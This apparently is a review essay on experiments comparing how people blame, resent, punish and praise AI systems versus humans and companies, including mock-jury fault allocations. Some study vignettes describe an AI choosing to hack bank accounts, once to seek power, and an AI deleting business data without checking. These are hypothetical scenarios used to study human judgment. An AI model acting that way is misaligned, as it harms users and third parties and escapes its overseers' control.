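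Removing humanlike features would also not stop people from holding AI responsible. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared an AI-powered warning system for cars with a mechanical one. Participants regarded both as mere tools, but they assigned a share of the responsibility only to the AI-powered one.

Explaining how a system works may do more to reduce blame. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), participants used an AI app to judge whether mushrooms were edible, then read that a wrong answer from such an app had poisoned someone. They blamed the AI less when the app had explained its classifications. A follow-up study found that blame for each party depended on whether people thought it had a duty to prevent the poisoning and could have done so. A company that wants customers to blame the right party could therefore say plainly who checks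 the AI's advice and what the AI cannot do, as well as leaving out humanlike details.

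## The same harmful decision made by a person, a company and an AI

Studies like Joo's compare different descriptions of an AI. They can't show whether people blame an AI more or less than they would blame a person, because no person in the stories makes the same decision. Other researchers have tested this by keeping the decision the same and changing who makes it.

### One fertiliser, three decision-makers

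In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story in which "Jarvis" manages potato fields for a farming company, Shill & Co. Jarvis was an employee for some participants, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd. for others, and a robot with AI that "can make its own decisions" for the rest. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and either knows about this side effect or doesn't. Either the season is dry and many local people become seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody does.

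Each participant read one of the 12 versions. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it. For each rating, the table shows how much of the variance each part of the story explained, leaving aside the variance explained by the other parts.

| Rating | Who Jarvis was | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill |
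|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.1% | 18.9% | 1.8% |
| Blame | 3.8% | 21.9% | 0.2% |
| Jarvis knew | 0.9% | 57.4% | 0.2% |
| Jarvis wanted to pollute | 0.6% | 13.2% | 0.0% |

Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected participants' judgments much more than whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Participants thought the decision was about equally wrong whoever made it. When Jarvis knew about the pollution, average blame was above the midpoint of the scale even for the robot. Participants did not think any of the three wanted to pollute the water.

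Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less than either, except when the robot didn't know about the pollution and nobody fell ill. In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer had predicted that participants would blame the employee most, the company less and the robot least. People rate the minds of corporations and AI systems in a similar pattern, but here they generally blamed only the company as much as a person.

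Stuart and Kneer think people blame robots because they attribute a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*) to them. Among the 181 participants who read about the robot, blame correlated at 0.57 with the belief that the robot knew about the pollution and at 0.47 with the belief that it wanted the pollution. Some of this correlation comes from the study's design, since the researchers told some participants that the robot knew and others that it didn't.

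### Did the robot know, or only "know"?

People also say that a thermostat "knows" the room is cold without meaning that it has a mind. Stuart and Kneer tested whether participants were speaking of the robot in this loose way. On a second screen, participants rated how much they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it, and was aware of it. Anyone who had been speaking loosely could agree less with the first statement than with the weaker ones. But participants did not favour the weaker wordings any more for the robot than for the employee or the company. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really do attribute knowledge to robots.

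Participants seem to have ignored the quotation marks, which weakens this test. Among those who read about the robot, ratings of the two "knew" statements correlated at 0.97. Participants also rated the two statements similarly for the human employee, although it would be odd to say that he only "knew" something he plainly did know. The statement about having information is a better test, because its meaning doesn't depend on punctuation. Even so, participants who agreed that the robot knew may only have been repeating the story, which included the sentence "Jarvis knows this".

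### Less blame when people fall ill

People usually blame someone more for taking a risk when it turns out badly. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* found, in ten experiments with 2,043 participants, that a harmful outcome makes the harm seem more likely in hindsight, which makes whoever took the risk seem more culpable. Stuart and Kneer found the usual pattern for the employee and the company when Jarvis didn't know about the pollution.

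Participants showed the opposite pattern when judging the robot, blaming it less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect*. Judging by the reported statistics, blame was lower by about 0.4 standard deviations whether or not the robot knew, but the difference was statistically significant only when it knew.

Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may play down the robot's guilt to stop a responsible human from escaping blame. If nobody is ill, people lose nothing by blaming the robot. Once people are ill, someone has to be held responsible, and a robot can't pay compensation or go to prison.

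The draft offers two other explanations. The first is that people use blame to teach. After a near miss, they blame the robot so that it will be more careful, but after real harm they want to teach the human, whom they see as the true cause. The second is that people want to make an example of someone, and unplugging one robot won't deter other robots. Stuart and Kneer point out that the second explanation doesn't account for why people blame the robot so much when there is no harm.

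A simpler possibility is that the harm made participants doubt the robot's competence. When the robot knowingly caused illness, they were less sure that it had known about the pollution than they were that the human had. They may have blamed it less because they thought it had malfunctioned or didn't understand what pollution does to people. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because it included no questions about how much blame Shill & Co. deserved.

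The inverse outcome effect may also not be real. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) asked 347 people to judge a robot in a similar story and found that the outcome did not significantly affect how much people blamed it. That was nearly twice as many people as judged a robot in the other experiment, so the study should have detected a drop in blame of 0.4 standard deviations. Its figures suggest that any drop was smaller than about 0.3. The stories differed, however, in that this robot knew only of a 20 per cent chance of pollution. Research by Joo-Wha Hong, which Stuart and Kneer cite, is also evidence against the effect. People blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same car accidents, and the difference grew with the amount of harm.

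### A robot that understands pollution

The main purpose of the experiment with 347 people was to find out how sophisticated a robot has to be before people blame it. Kneer and Stuart described three versions of Jarvis:

- The simplest robot has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health.
- The middle robot also has those two concepts, can hold a conversation, and forms and tests hypotheses about what people are thinking.
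- The most advanced robot can do all this and has something like emotions. It learns "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two. They were also much less willing to say it knew it was putting people's health at risk, even though all three robots had the same information about the 20 per cent chance of pollution. They seem to have thought that a robot can't know it is endangering people's health if it doesn't know what health is. They still judged its action about as wrong as the other robots' actions.

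The quasi-emotions made no significant difference to blame. This supports the idea that blame for a machine depends on whether it understands harm, not on whether it has feelings. If typecasting applied, a robot capable of distress should have received less blame than one that merely understood people. However, an overheating motor may not have persuaded anyone that the robot could suffer.

Kneer and Stuart also conclude that a more sophisticated robot takes blame away from the company that uses it. Participants thought Shill & Co. had acted more wrongly, and had known more about the risk, when it used the simplest robot. They tended to blame the company more too, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Even if the difference is real, blaming the sophisticated robot more may not be why participants blamed the company less. Letting a machine with no concept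 of human health choose farm chemicals is careless, and participants could blame the company for that without considering how much blame the robot deserved.

### Blame for failing to act

People sometimes blame robots more than humans for doing nothing. In a standard moral dilemma, four people will die unless someone takes an action that kills one other person. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) found in two experiments with 316 participants that people expect a robot to sacrifice the one more strongly than they expect a human to. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports three further studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and did the opposite for humans. According to Stuart and Kneer's summary, participants blamed a humanlike robot much as they blamed a human, but when a robot looked more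 mechanical, they blamed it more than a human for failing to act. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reports similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States.

One explanation is that people excuse a human who can't bring himself to kill, but don't accept the same excuse from a robot. Even so, people would not judge robots more harshly for every failure to act. Maninger and Shank describe a study in which people blamed a human more than an automated drone for cancelling a military strike that commanders had approved. The human was disobeying superiors, and participants apparently did not see the drone as part of the chain of command in the same way.

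People also do not always want robots to save the greatest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments in which a robot could rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent person. Studies of even the standard dilemma have produced conflicting results. In a study by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, summarised in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants blamed an AI more than a human for taking action.

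### "It was programmed to do that"

Outside these dilemmas, people often judge a machine's act to be nearly as wrong as a human's but blame the machine far less. Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, compared six kinds of wrong: harm, unfairness, betrayal, subversion of authority, degradation and oppression. In their second study, 281 people each judged six one-sentence scenes in which the wrongdoers were either humans or machines. In one scene, a worker at a weight-loss kiosk, or the kiosk itself, comments on how fat a woman looks in her jeans. In another, a human or robot referee makes bad calls that help a favoured team.

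| Judgment | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Blame (1–5) | 3.88 | 2.34 |
| Ability to change the outcome (1–4) | 3.60 | 2.01 |
| Share of acts judged intentional | 81.7% | 44.2% |

The last two rows explain most of the difference in blame. When Maninger and Shank controlled for wrongness, ability, intention, reasons and responsibility, the gap almost disappeared. Machines then received slightly more blame than humans for unfairness and slightly less for betrayal. People therefore seem to apply similar standards to both, but to think the machine couldn't help what it did. Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) examined participants' own explanations in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*. Participants often described AIs as programmed, and so as not intending what happened. They saw humans either as fully responsible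 or as having made an innocent mistake.

Before statistical controls, people blamed machines less than humans for every kind of wrong, including direct harm. Maninger and Shank make an exception for direct harm, for which they think people blame machines and humans about equally, but this is true only after the controls. A woman insulted by a kiosk may find the remark as cruel as one from a member of staff, but she is likely to blame the kiosk less because she doubts that it meant to be cruel.

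Participants were also less likely to see some acts as wrong when a machine did them. In the scenes about subverting authority, such as one in which a robot turns its back on a user who is questioning its work, 39 per cent saw nothing morally wrong, compared with 18 per cent when a human did the same. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used stories based on seven real incidents, including one in which an AI judging a beauty contest chose almost only light-skinned winners. Even among participants who read about the harmful outcomes, only 43.5 per cent were sure that a moral violation had occurred.

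Intention may also explain why Meier and colleagues found no difference between humans and machines that broke a norm. They attribute the result to people seeing the machines as autonomous. Stuart and Kneer's robot could also make its own decisions, and the gap in blame was small. The largest gap was in Maninger and Shank's study, which included kiosks, voting booths and other machines that few people would think of as having intentions.

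### When a human and an AI rob a bank together

Many harms involve both a human and an AI, so how much people blame one may depend on what the other did. Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote stories for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* in which a user and an AI system are both involved in hacking bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States gave each party a separate blame rating from 0 to 100.

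When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack the accounts, participants blamed the AI more than the user (74 against 50). They blamed the user more than the AI (87 against 47) when the user told the AI to hack the accounts. In a third version, the user made no request, and the AI decided to seek power and hacked the accounts to pay for it. Participants blamed the AI no more in this version (73) than when the user had asked for money, and they still gave the user a blame score of 49.

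Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out. This let them compare blame for a human and an AI that did the same thing.

| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked them on instruction | 87 | 47 |
| Asked the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Was asked only to make money and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

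The human received more blame than the AI in every role. The gap was widest, at 40 points, for following an instruction, presumably because people think a human can refuse to commit a crime and doubt that an AI can. It was narrowest when the hacker chose the method. By analogy, the injured woman's sister might blame a chatbot that devised a near-starvation diet more than she blames the woman who asked for help losing weight, but less than she would blame a human dietician for the same plan.

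However, the AI hacker always has a human instructor and the human hacker always has an AI one, so participants may have blamed the AI less partly because there was a human to blame. A version with two humans and another with two separate AIs would help to test this.

Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments gives some evidence against the idea that people blame an AI less when a human is also to blame. They added a developer who had either ignored safety test results or never run the tests. Participants held the developer highly responsible and lowered their ratings of the user, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. If people play down a machine's guilt so that they can blame a responsible human, adding a negligent developer should have reduced blame for the AI. Shank and DeSanti's results also fit poorly with that idea, because a moral violation made participants judge the AI's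 conduct as more wrong, but not that of the organisation, the programmers or the users.

Carro and Lagnado also divided the AI into a large language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool more than the model (79 versus 70). Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had acted no differently. A company that describes its product as several cooperating systems might therefore draw attention away from the user, even when people rate each party independently.

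Studies of cars are no clearer about whom people blame when humans and machines share control. Nguyen and colleagues cite one in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

Their own mock jurors blamed generative AI most often in the two cases where the company running it had also helped cause the harm. One was the case of the leaked manuscript, and in the other the AI deleted a company's business data. In the deletion case, 37 per cent of responses assigned the AI some fault, compared with 16 per cent in a case about a fake kidnapping. The jurors disagreed about whether the AI was separate from the company. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first", and gave the company none.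 Another gave the AI 35 per cent, reasoning that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

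## Anger, punishment and damages after harm by an AI

The juror who gave an AI 65 per cent of the fault for the lost data may have been angry with it, or may only have been working out who deleted the files. A few researchers have asked people directly about anger, punishment and praise, and their answers don't always match the blame ratings.

### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, based their stories on a real case. Amazon had developed an algorithm to screen job applications, and it marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In the main experiment, 770 Americans read about AeonTech, a fictional company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening rated them lower than men. Some participants read that a human resources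 specialist did the screening, and the others read that a self-learning algorithm did.

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discriminatory actions. The average was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. Bigman and colleagues call this gap the *algorithmic outrage deficit*, although participants were still quite outraged when the algorithm discriminated.

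The gap was not statistically significant among the first 240 participants, so the researchers recruited about 560 more. Adding participants after a nearly significant result makes a chance finding more likely, but the final result was strong and the gap appeared in five more experiments. It ranged from 0.26 standard deviations in a British sample of 1,503 people to 0.80 in a sample of 122 who read about racial discrimination. The outrage measure in those five experiments also included ratings of how unjust, immoral and wrong the actions were. Someone could give high ratings on these without feeling anything, so the AeonTech experiment is better evidence about anger.

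Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the gap was largest for those who said they knew most about AI, so ignorance of how algorithms work probably doesn't explain it. *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also found weaker moral responses to unethical decisions by AI than by humans, and attributed this to people seeing less agency and less experience (the capacity to feel) in AI. If people simply blamed an entity more when they thought it felt less, they would condemn a machine more strongly for its low perceived experience.

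### Prejudice, programmers and companies

Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged at an algorithm because they see it as less prejudiced. AeonTech's algorithm scored 59 out of 100 on questions such as whether it was sexist and disliked women, while the specialist scored 75. After the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the difference in outrage disappeared. This fits Strawson's account of resentment, because an algorithm seems to bear less ill will. But the adjustment can't show whether the perceived prejudice or the outrage came first, since people who are already angry may be more likely to call an algorithm sexist.

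Another experiment therefore varied what participants knew about the algorithm's programmers. After exclusions, 783 people from the United States and Canada rated prejudice and outrage from 1 to 7.

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company hostile to women | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with no word about its programmers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
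| An algorithm from a company that treats women equally | 3.79 | 4.96 |

An algorithm from a sexist company provoked as much outrage as a human did. This supports the link between prejudice and outrage, but it is unclear whom people were angry with. They may have been thinking of the programmers. Bigman and colleagues asked about the algorithm's actions or behaviour rather than the algorithm itself, because participants might not regard an algorithm as a suitable target. Participants could therefore have been outraged by what the algorithm did without resenting it, as people can be with an unfair law.

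A third way of changing perceived prejudice gave a different result. The researchers told some participants that the algorithm was "just like a human being" and formed its own tastes and opinions, and others that it was a tool for computing information. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 but left outrage at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that the extra perceived prejudice added about 9 points of outrage, while some other effect of humanlikeness, perhaps greater trust or forgiveness, removed about 9. The second effect is only what remained after a statistical adjustment, so trust and forgiveness are guesses at its cause.

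Joo found that people rated an AI as more at fault when it was described as humanlike. If such a description does not also raise outrage, people can blame an AI more without getting angrier about what it did. However, the two experiments used different stories and questions, and nobody seems to have asked the same participants about both fault and outrage.

Using an algorithm gave the company only partial protection from anger. In an experiment, 458 people rated their outrage at AeonTech's hiring practices before and after learning about the discrimination. Their outrage rose from 24 to 65 when the company used an algorithm, and from 11 to 60 when it used a human. The increase was smaller for the algorithm, but people disliked the use of an algorithm to begin with, and the final ratings did not differ significantly.

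The difference was clearer for legal liability. When 225 men judged whether AeonTech was liable for *intentional* discrimination, their average rating was 49 out of 100 if an algorithm had done the screening and 67 if a human had. The law they read about requires proof of intentional prejudice, so participants who saw less prejudice in the algorithm had good reason to find the company less liable.

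### Wanting to punish a machine without expecting it to work

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) had 3,315 Americans each read about harm done by an AI program, a robot or a human, in either medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the punishment they wanted averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the human. They held the machines moderately responsible (1.48, against 2.34 for the human) but thought them barely aware of their actions (0.54, against 1.92).

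The average answer was 1.42, but participants were split on how much punishment they wanted. The standard deviation was 1.28, higher than the 1.12 it would have been if equal numbers had chosen each of the four answers, so a large share must have wanted either no punishment or the most the scale allowed.

Participants who were going to judge a machine also answered general questions about punishing machines, on a scale from −2 to 2. The last column shows how strongly each answer was associated with the wish to punish.

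| Belief about AI systems and robots | Average | Correlation with wish to punish |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing them would satisfy retribution | −0.89 | 0.28 |
| Punishing them would deter them | −0.75 | 0.34 |
| They can learn from their wrongdoing | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| They should be able to hold assets | −0.96 | 0.11 |
| They should have some physical independence | −0.55 | 0.21 |

On average, people wanted some punishment for machines but doubted that it would deter them or satisfy retribution. They also refused machines the property and freedom that the law would need in order to punish them. A court can't collect damages from something that owns nothing, and imprisoning a robot that has no freedom to lose makes little sense. The correlations with deterrence and retribution are weak enough that many individuals probably held these conflicting views together.

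Reform was the only purpose participants thought punishment could serve. Lima and colleagues suggest that this might be the main reason people want to punish machines, but participants who thought machines could learn from their mistakes did not want to punish them any more than the others did (a correlation of −0.02).

These results make sense for something that people see as able to act but not to suffer. Punishment reverses the moral dyad, because the wrongdoer becomes the one acted on. A machine can seem to deserve punishment just by looking like an agent. But retribution means making a wrongdoer suffer, so retribution against a machine will seem meaningless unless people also see it as a moral patient, able to suffer. The woman who fainted on the stairs might think her chatbot deserves punishment for its advice but have no idea how anyone could punish it.

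This explanation goes beyond the data, since Lima and colleagues asked about awareness, not agency or experience. The very low awareness ratings also suggest that participants did not see the machines as full moral agents.

The conflict may also be milder than it looks. Participants gave their general views before they read about the harm, and the story may have changed some of those views. Some participants may have understood "punishment" as reprogramming. Lima and colleagues also point out that punishing a machine could teach other people that an action is wrong, even if the machine felt nothing.

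*Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that punishing an AI's developers and users will not necessarily provide the satisfaction that punishing the AI would. If Lima and colleagues' participants are right that punishing the AI would not satisfy retribution either, some victims may find no punishment adequate. The participants wanted to punish the machine, but they also thought that the people and companies connected with it, such as its manufacturer and its supervisor, deserved punishment.

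### Who pays when jurors blame the AI

Victims often need money more than revenge, and an AI has no money to pay them. The mock-jury study by Nguyen and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows how blaming an AI could affect compensation. The victim had lost $100,000 in every case. Jurors assigned percentages of fault rather than a sum of money, and those percentages determined how much of the loss the victim could recover and from whom.

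Jurors were first trained to count conduct as fault only if a careful party would have acted differently, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. The percentages of fault they assigned are therefore a poor guide to anger. Some jurors applied the test of carefulness to the AI itself, and one gave it 40 per cent of the fault for deleting a shop's data because of "the lack of care".

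The details of the cases also matter. In the weight-loss case, the AI suggested a diet that the victim's doctor later described as safe, and it warned anyone with a kidney condition to see a doctor first. A friend passed the plan on and suggested adding a weekly 24-hour fast. The victim, who had a kidney condition, ignored the warning and ended up in hospital. Unsurprisingly, few jurors blamed the AI, and the victim's share averaged 64 per cent once jurors could no longer choose the AI. Jurors would presumably blame a chatbot more if it recommended near-starvation. In the data case, where the shop owner had ignored two emails recommending backups, the victim's share averaged 41 per cent.

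Three jurors in the manuscript case began with the same split (victim 10 per cent, company 40, user 35, AI 15). The table shows what reassigning the AI's share can cost. It applies two of the study's rules, deducting the victim's own share from the compensation and making each defendant pay only for its own share.

| What the juror did with the AI's 15 per cent | Victim / company / user | Victim gets if both can pay | Victim gets if the user has no money |
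|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Raised every share in proportion | 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Raised the victim's and user's shares and cut the company's | 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The company would pay $55,000 under the first split and $30,000 under the last, although all three jurors had originally blamed it to the same degree. Of the 71 responses that moved some of the AI's fault to someone other than the company, 23 moved it only to the victim, 31 only to the user and 17 to both. One juror in the weight-loss case explained why the company should take on the AI's fault instead: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

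Nguyen and colleagues recommend *joint and several liability* for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under this rule, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is at fault. The manuscript's author would then get $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 from the company even if the user had no money. The rule would not restore any money the author lost by being assigned a larger share of the fault.

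Such rules might lead jurors to adjust their findings to get victims more money. The researchers tested this by explaining to some jurors a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that denies any compensation to a victim with half the fault or more. Only 10 of 258 responses then crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had not heard about it. One of the ten lowered the shop owner's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, a change worth $51,000 to the owner. Across all the rules, jurors became about 4 percentage points more likely to end up on the side that favours the victim, though the margin of error around that estimate almost includes zero.

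Real juries could behave differently. All the participants had a university degree and worked alone, while jurors deliberate together. A real jury normally couldn't assign fault to the AI, so nobody would see how much of the fault assigned to the victim had started as blame for the AI.

### Less praise for good decisions

Moral typecasting applies to heroes and villains alike, so if people see an AI as a moral agent, they should praise it for a good decision about as readily as they blame it for a bad one.

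*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) examined decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. The 394 Americans in the analysis each considered eight cases based on real defendants in Florida, four involving an AI program and four a human judge. In one study the AI or human advised another judge, and in the other the AI or human made the decision. Participants rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that the AI or human deserved blame when things turned out badly or praise when they turned out well.

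Participants blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar degree but praised the AI 0.46 points less. Praise did not differ significantly between AI and human advisers. The similar blame ratings are less striking because participants tended to disagree that either the AI or the human deserved blame.

Lima and colleagues suggest that people use praise to encourage good behaviour and to communicate what they value, which may seem pointless with a machine. They acknowledge that the same could be true of blame, but argue that people have an impulse to blame whoever caused a harm and no equally strong impulse to praise.

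Effort could also explain the gap. Robbins and colleagues found that people praise good behaviour more when it seems to have been difficult. A judge who releases the right defendant may have found it hard to decide, but few people would imagine that a bail program did. People might also expect the program to get it right, just as drivers complain when a satnav misdirects them but don't usually praise it for a correct route.

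People also treat praise and blame differently when they judge humans. In *New Empirical Study on Standing to Praise* (2026), 504 people judged whether a doctor or a friend was in a position to praise or blame a man for how he looked after his health. They thought a friend could praise him but not blame him, while a doctor could do both. A gap between praise and blame for AI may therefore reflect general differences between praise and blame. Only a comparison with a human who made the same decision, like the one in the bail study, can show that it matters whether the decision-maker is a machine.

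Bigman and colleagues measured praise for a company as well as condemnation. Their 211 participants compared two firms with similar hiring records, one of which screened applicants with an algorithm and the other with a human. When both firms hired unusually few women, negative ratings averaged 54 for the firm with the algorithm and 60 for the other. When both hired unusually many, positive ratings averaged 42 and 51. The algorithm therefore reduced praise more than condemnation. However, some participants may not have seen hiring more women as good in this case, because the screener rated women more favourably than men, which they may have regarded as discrimination too.

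In both studies, people gave less credit when an algorithm made a good decision, but they condemned a bad decision less only in the hiring study. This fits poorly with the idea that people see AI as a moral agent in Gray and Wegner's sense, though two studies are limited evidence and the praise in one of them was not for the AI.

Neither study measured gratitude. Someone who says that a bail program deserves praise has received nothing from it to be grateful for. A better test would start with people whom an AI had helped. The user whose chatbot persuaded her to call an ambulance for a stroke could say whether she felt grateful to the chatbot, grateful to the company or simply lucky. Her typing "thank you" would not be enough evidence of gratitude, because she could just be being polite.

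### From ratings to behaviour

Researchers have directly measured outrage, praise and the wish to punish, although mostly with stories about harm to strangers. The outrage in these studies is closer to indignation than to resentment, because the participants had not been harmed themselves. Most other studies of blame did not measure anger, so it can only be inferred. In one experiment by Carro and Lagnado, 50 participants gave an AI system 78 out of 100 for blame and its user 45. They also rated how far each had caused the harm and could have foreseen it. Participants could have given these answers whether they were furious or calm.

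Ratings also involve no money, whereas *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could punish each other financially. One player's performance affected another player's pay, and the first player could delegate the task to another person or to an algorithm. The second player could then raise or cut the first player's pay. Players lost less when their algorithm did badly than when they did badly themselves, but delegating to a person did not reduce the punishment. The experiment shows that using a machine can soften anger at its user, but because the punishment fell on the user, it can't show whether anyone was angry with the machine.

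*Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring behaviour towards an AI. In the study, 500 people divided resources between themselves and a human or AI partner after they and the partner had estimated numbers of dots. Participants treated human and AI partners similarly and were more generous when the partner's decision matched their own. People may reward an AI for agreeing with them, but the partners had not harmed anyone, so the study does not show whether people would punish an AI for causing harm.

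In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman studied whether people use an AI to shed responsibility for a selfish choice, not how they treat the AI afterwards. Participants had $10 to divide with another person and could bring ChatGPT, a real commercial system, into the decision, but doing so made the experiment take longer.

None of these experiments let people punish or reward a real AI system for something it had done to them. Kawai and colleagues' game, in which participants lost money to a small robot, could be adapted to do this. After the last round, each player could pay 20 yen to wipe out the robot's winnings or to add to them. Paying to wipe them out would suggest anger at the robot rather than a detached assessment of damages, provided the player knew that the robot would never play again and that nobody else would find out.
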